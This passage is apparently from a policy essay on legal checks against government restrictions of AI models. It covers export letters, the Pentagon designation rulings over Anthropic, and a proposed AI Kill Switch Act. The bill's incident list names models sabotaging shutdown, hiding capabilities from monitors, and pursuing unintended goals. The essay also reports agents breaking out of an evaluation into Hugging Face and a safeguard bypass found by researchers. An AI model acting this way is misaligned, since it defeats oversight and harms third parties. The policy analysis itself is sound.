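The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. A company therefore can't ask a judge whether an is-informed letter was arbitrary or supported by substantial evidence. The government doesn't have to meet even the low standard in *Biestek*, which requires "more than a mere scintilla" of evidence. But Commerce can impose a fine only after a formal hearing, so Anthropic could have demanded a hearing over a fine for disobeying the order, though not over the order itself.

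Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their legal powers. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court said judges could hear both, even as it upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export law. Companies rarely win the second kind, which the Supreme Court in 2025 compared to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

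Legion LegalTech, an American company and Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built its platform on. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion also argued that the model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from sanctions law.

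Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. The government could have argued that the order barred only foreigners, so Anthropic had itself chosen to cut off Legion, although Lutnick reportedly intended a full shutdown. After 30 June, it could also have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would always end before a judge could rule on it, but Legion would have to show that it was likely to be affected again.

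### Two courts and two definitions

The Pentagon cases are the best available test of how far judges defer to the government about an AI company. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's refusal to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, rather than to any risk that the model might help attackers. It argued that it could not trust a supplier that insisted on restrictions.

The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. Michael had written the memo one business day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were very close to a deal. Lin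 agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that even maximum deference could not make up for the missing evidence.

On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the other designation, which was made under the broader definition in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so the majority thought it could "manipulate" the product and deny the Pentagon some of its functions, however good its intentions. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude altogether instead of examining every contractor's use of it.

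Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the Act, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk being called a security threat. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The law scholar Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress itself had described the threats it had in mind.

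The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law. The courts therefore disagreed less about the evidence than about what it had to prove. Undisputed facts were enough under the broad definition. Every developer that trains new versions of a model would meet that definition, so it does little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones. Similarly, if a law let officials restrict any model that *could* help an attacker, the government would win nearly every case, even under a strict standard of proof.

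On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

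### When the Pentagon's evidence failed

In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for helping to build "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

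Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing that March, in *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*. He found that the award and Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI did little to show that the company belonged to or was affiliated with the Chinese military, because hundreds of other business people had won the same award and both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon had failed to meet even the undemanding substantial-evidence test. In May it agreed to drop the listing.

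Chinese companies have kept using this route. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI, which had challenged its listing over due process, evidence and the Pentagon's explanation (Garcia, 2026). All these companies could challenge the evidence because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to the list. The Act does not apply to is-informed letters, so a Chinese phone maker had a better chance to contest the Pentagon's evidence in 2021 than an American AI company had to contest Commerce's in 2026.

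Anthropic might have lost on the evidence even under the ordinary test, because Amazon's bypass worked. But courts applying that Act usually set aside a decision that an agency has not explained, so the letter's lack of explanation would have been a bigger problem for the government.

### Interim rulings and expiry dates

Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March, asking a California court to suspend one and the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other while the cases continued. The California court did so after 17 days, compared with the six weeks Xiaomi had waited for its injunction. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The court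 agreed to expedite the case but still took 200 days from petition to judgment.

The June order lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had sued on the night the order arrived and the court had moved as fast as the one in California, it would have won a suspension only one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. The court might also have refused to suspend the order. A judge would have compared the harm from suspending it with the harm from leaving it in place, much as an official compares the harms of the two errors. For Fable 5, the harm from leaving the order in place would have included losses to users as well as to the company.

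Because courts are slow, an expiry date may protect a developer better than an appeal. Export rules set no expiry date for an is-informed letter, but they do set one for another emergency measure, the temporary denial order, which stops a suspected violator from exporting. The target of such an order gets more procedural protection than Anthropic did. Commerce needs evidence that a violation is imminent, and the order lasts at most 180 days unless an official renews it. The target can also appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation.

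American courts set a tighter limit on restraining orders granted without hearing the other side, which normally expire after 14 days. A similar limit on orders restricting an AI model would make the government return with better evidence or let the order expire. In the pumping-station case, two weeks would give the agency time to test the developer's monitoring. But a short limit would be dangerous if testers needed months, as they might for a biological threat. An agency should therefore be able to extend the order by showing what it has learned and what it still has to test.

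### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), Representative Ted Lieu's bill dated 13 July 2026, would create an emergency power specifically for AI. The Homeland Security secretary could order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The response would have to be proportionate, and a developer that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day.

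The bill counts four things as incidents:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill would therefore not have covered the dispute over Fable 5, in which researchers found a bypass and nobody reported any harm. A government that believed a test had revealed a dangerous capability would have to wait for an incident or go back to export controls.

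The exclusion may also exempt too many incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this was structured testing, although the victim was a real company. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define "other structured testing".

The bill's timetable closely resembles the one for emergency suspensions in aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks an airline or pilot is an immediate danger, it can suspend their certificate at once. The airline or pilot can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency.

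| | AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency aviation orders |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first challenge | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Who hears it | The secretary who issued the order | The NTSB |
| Time to decide | Five days, after which silence means refusal | Five days |
| Effect on the order | It stays in force meanwhile | It stays in force meanwhile, but the NTSB suspends it if there is no emergency |
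| Next step | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order | NTSB decides the whole case within 60 days, then a court |

The main difference is who hears the first challenge. Under the bill, it is the same secretary who ordered the shutdown. To grant the challenge, the secretary would have to admit within a week that shutting down a major product was a mistake, but can reject it by doing nothing. Challenges to FAA decisions go to the NTSB, which did not make the original decision, and the FAA has to prove its case there.

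The bill sets no standard of proof. It mentions "evidence of a credible risk", but only as a factor for the secretary to consider when writing rules about gradual measures. Congress would get a report on the determination, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to give the developer reasons. The developer would have 48 hours to respond, and might have to do so without seeing the case against it. A court could at least offer the developer more than it could have offered Anthropic in June. The bill doesn't specify how judges should review an order, so the ordinary rules would presumably apply, and a judge could ask whether the decision was arbitrary. The bill also sets no expiry date.

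### Amodei's plans and the charge of capture

Days before the June letter arrived, Dario Amodei published an essay proposing that government officials could block a model found, after third-party assessment, to present "unacceptable risks" (quoted in Rozenshtein). He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Like the export regulation, Amodei's plan uses the word "unacceptable" without giving a probability. The main improvement is that a block would need findings from testers outside the company and, ideally, outside the department that made the decision, whereas Lutnick could act on whatever his officials told him.

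In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. These measures would apply earlier than the June order did, while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Officials would have to judge what a model might become able to do, which is harder to test than what it can already do. However, a mistaken block would not take a product away from customers who already depend on it.

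Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that established companies support rules they can afford but smaller rivals can't, then help write the details. The industry's role in drafting the jailbreak severity scale gives that worry some basis. A mandatory wait could also benefit whichever company is ahead.

A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Anthropic would be among the first companies restrained by such a power. Rozenshtein, who has no model to sell, also wanted Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to exempt small developers and to keep the leading companies from setting the thresholds. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to export officials, because an official with no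 published standard can favour one company just as easily, without outsiders being able to tell.

### An expert panel

A judge with no technical training is poorly equipped to decide whether a bypass gave access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what was later called a science court. Scientists on each side of a dispute would argue before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who would rule only on the facts. Elected officials would still decide what to do. A government task force recommended an experiment with the idea in 1976, but no permanent court followed.

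For an AI model, the panel could rule on capability, uplift and safeguards, which testers can examine. The government would still decide how much risk to accept. It would not always be clear which of the two should decide a question. For example, whether the output that Amazon's researchers obtained was "dangerous" is partly a judgement about which attackers matter.

The FDA used a panel of this kind to review the sweetener aspartame, whose 1974 approval it had suspended after objections about safety. In 1980 the panel of three scientists found that aspartame probably didn't cause the brain damage some critics feared, but recommended against approval until further tests had ruled out brain tumours. The recommendation was only advisory, and a new FDA commissioner overruled it the next year and let aspartame go on sale, after a dispute that had lasted seven years.

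A panel on AI models would have to be much faster, with members who already have security clearances and can start within a day. Many of the people with the right skills work for the leading developers, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. The law would also have to specify what happens when the government disagrees with the panel. If officials can overrule it freely, the panel adds little except publicity. Requiring officials to justify overruling it with written reasons of the same technical quality as its findings, as the EU court did in *Pfizer*, would give the panel influence without giving it the final decision.

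### Proving fault after harm

Governments can also leave a model on sale and sue its developer if something goes wrong. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A lawsuit of this kind avoids much of the uncertainty in the disputes over Fable 5, because the agents have already broken into a company and nobody has to predict whether they could. California still has to prove, normally on a preponderance of the evidence, that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in and that better safeguards would have prevented it. OpenAI keeps selling its products in the meantime, so there is no risk of restricting them wrongly while the case is decided.

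The threat of damages can make developers more careful without requiring an official to judge a model in advance. But it works only if someone can trace the harm to the developer's model and the developer could pay for it. An attacker who used Fable 5 to plan part of an intrusion, and a free model for the rest, might leave no evidence of which one mattered. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could compensate Hugging Face many times over, but it could not pay for the harm from a pandemic.
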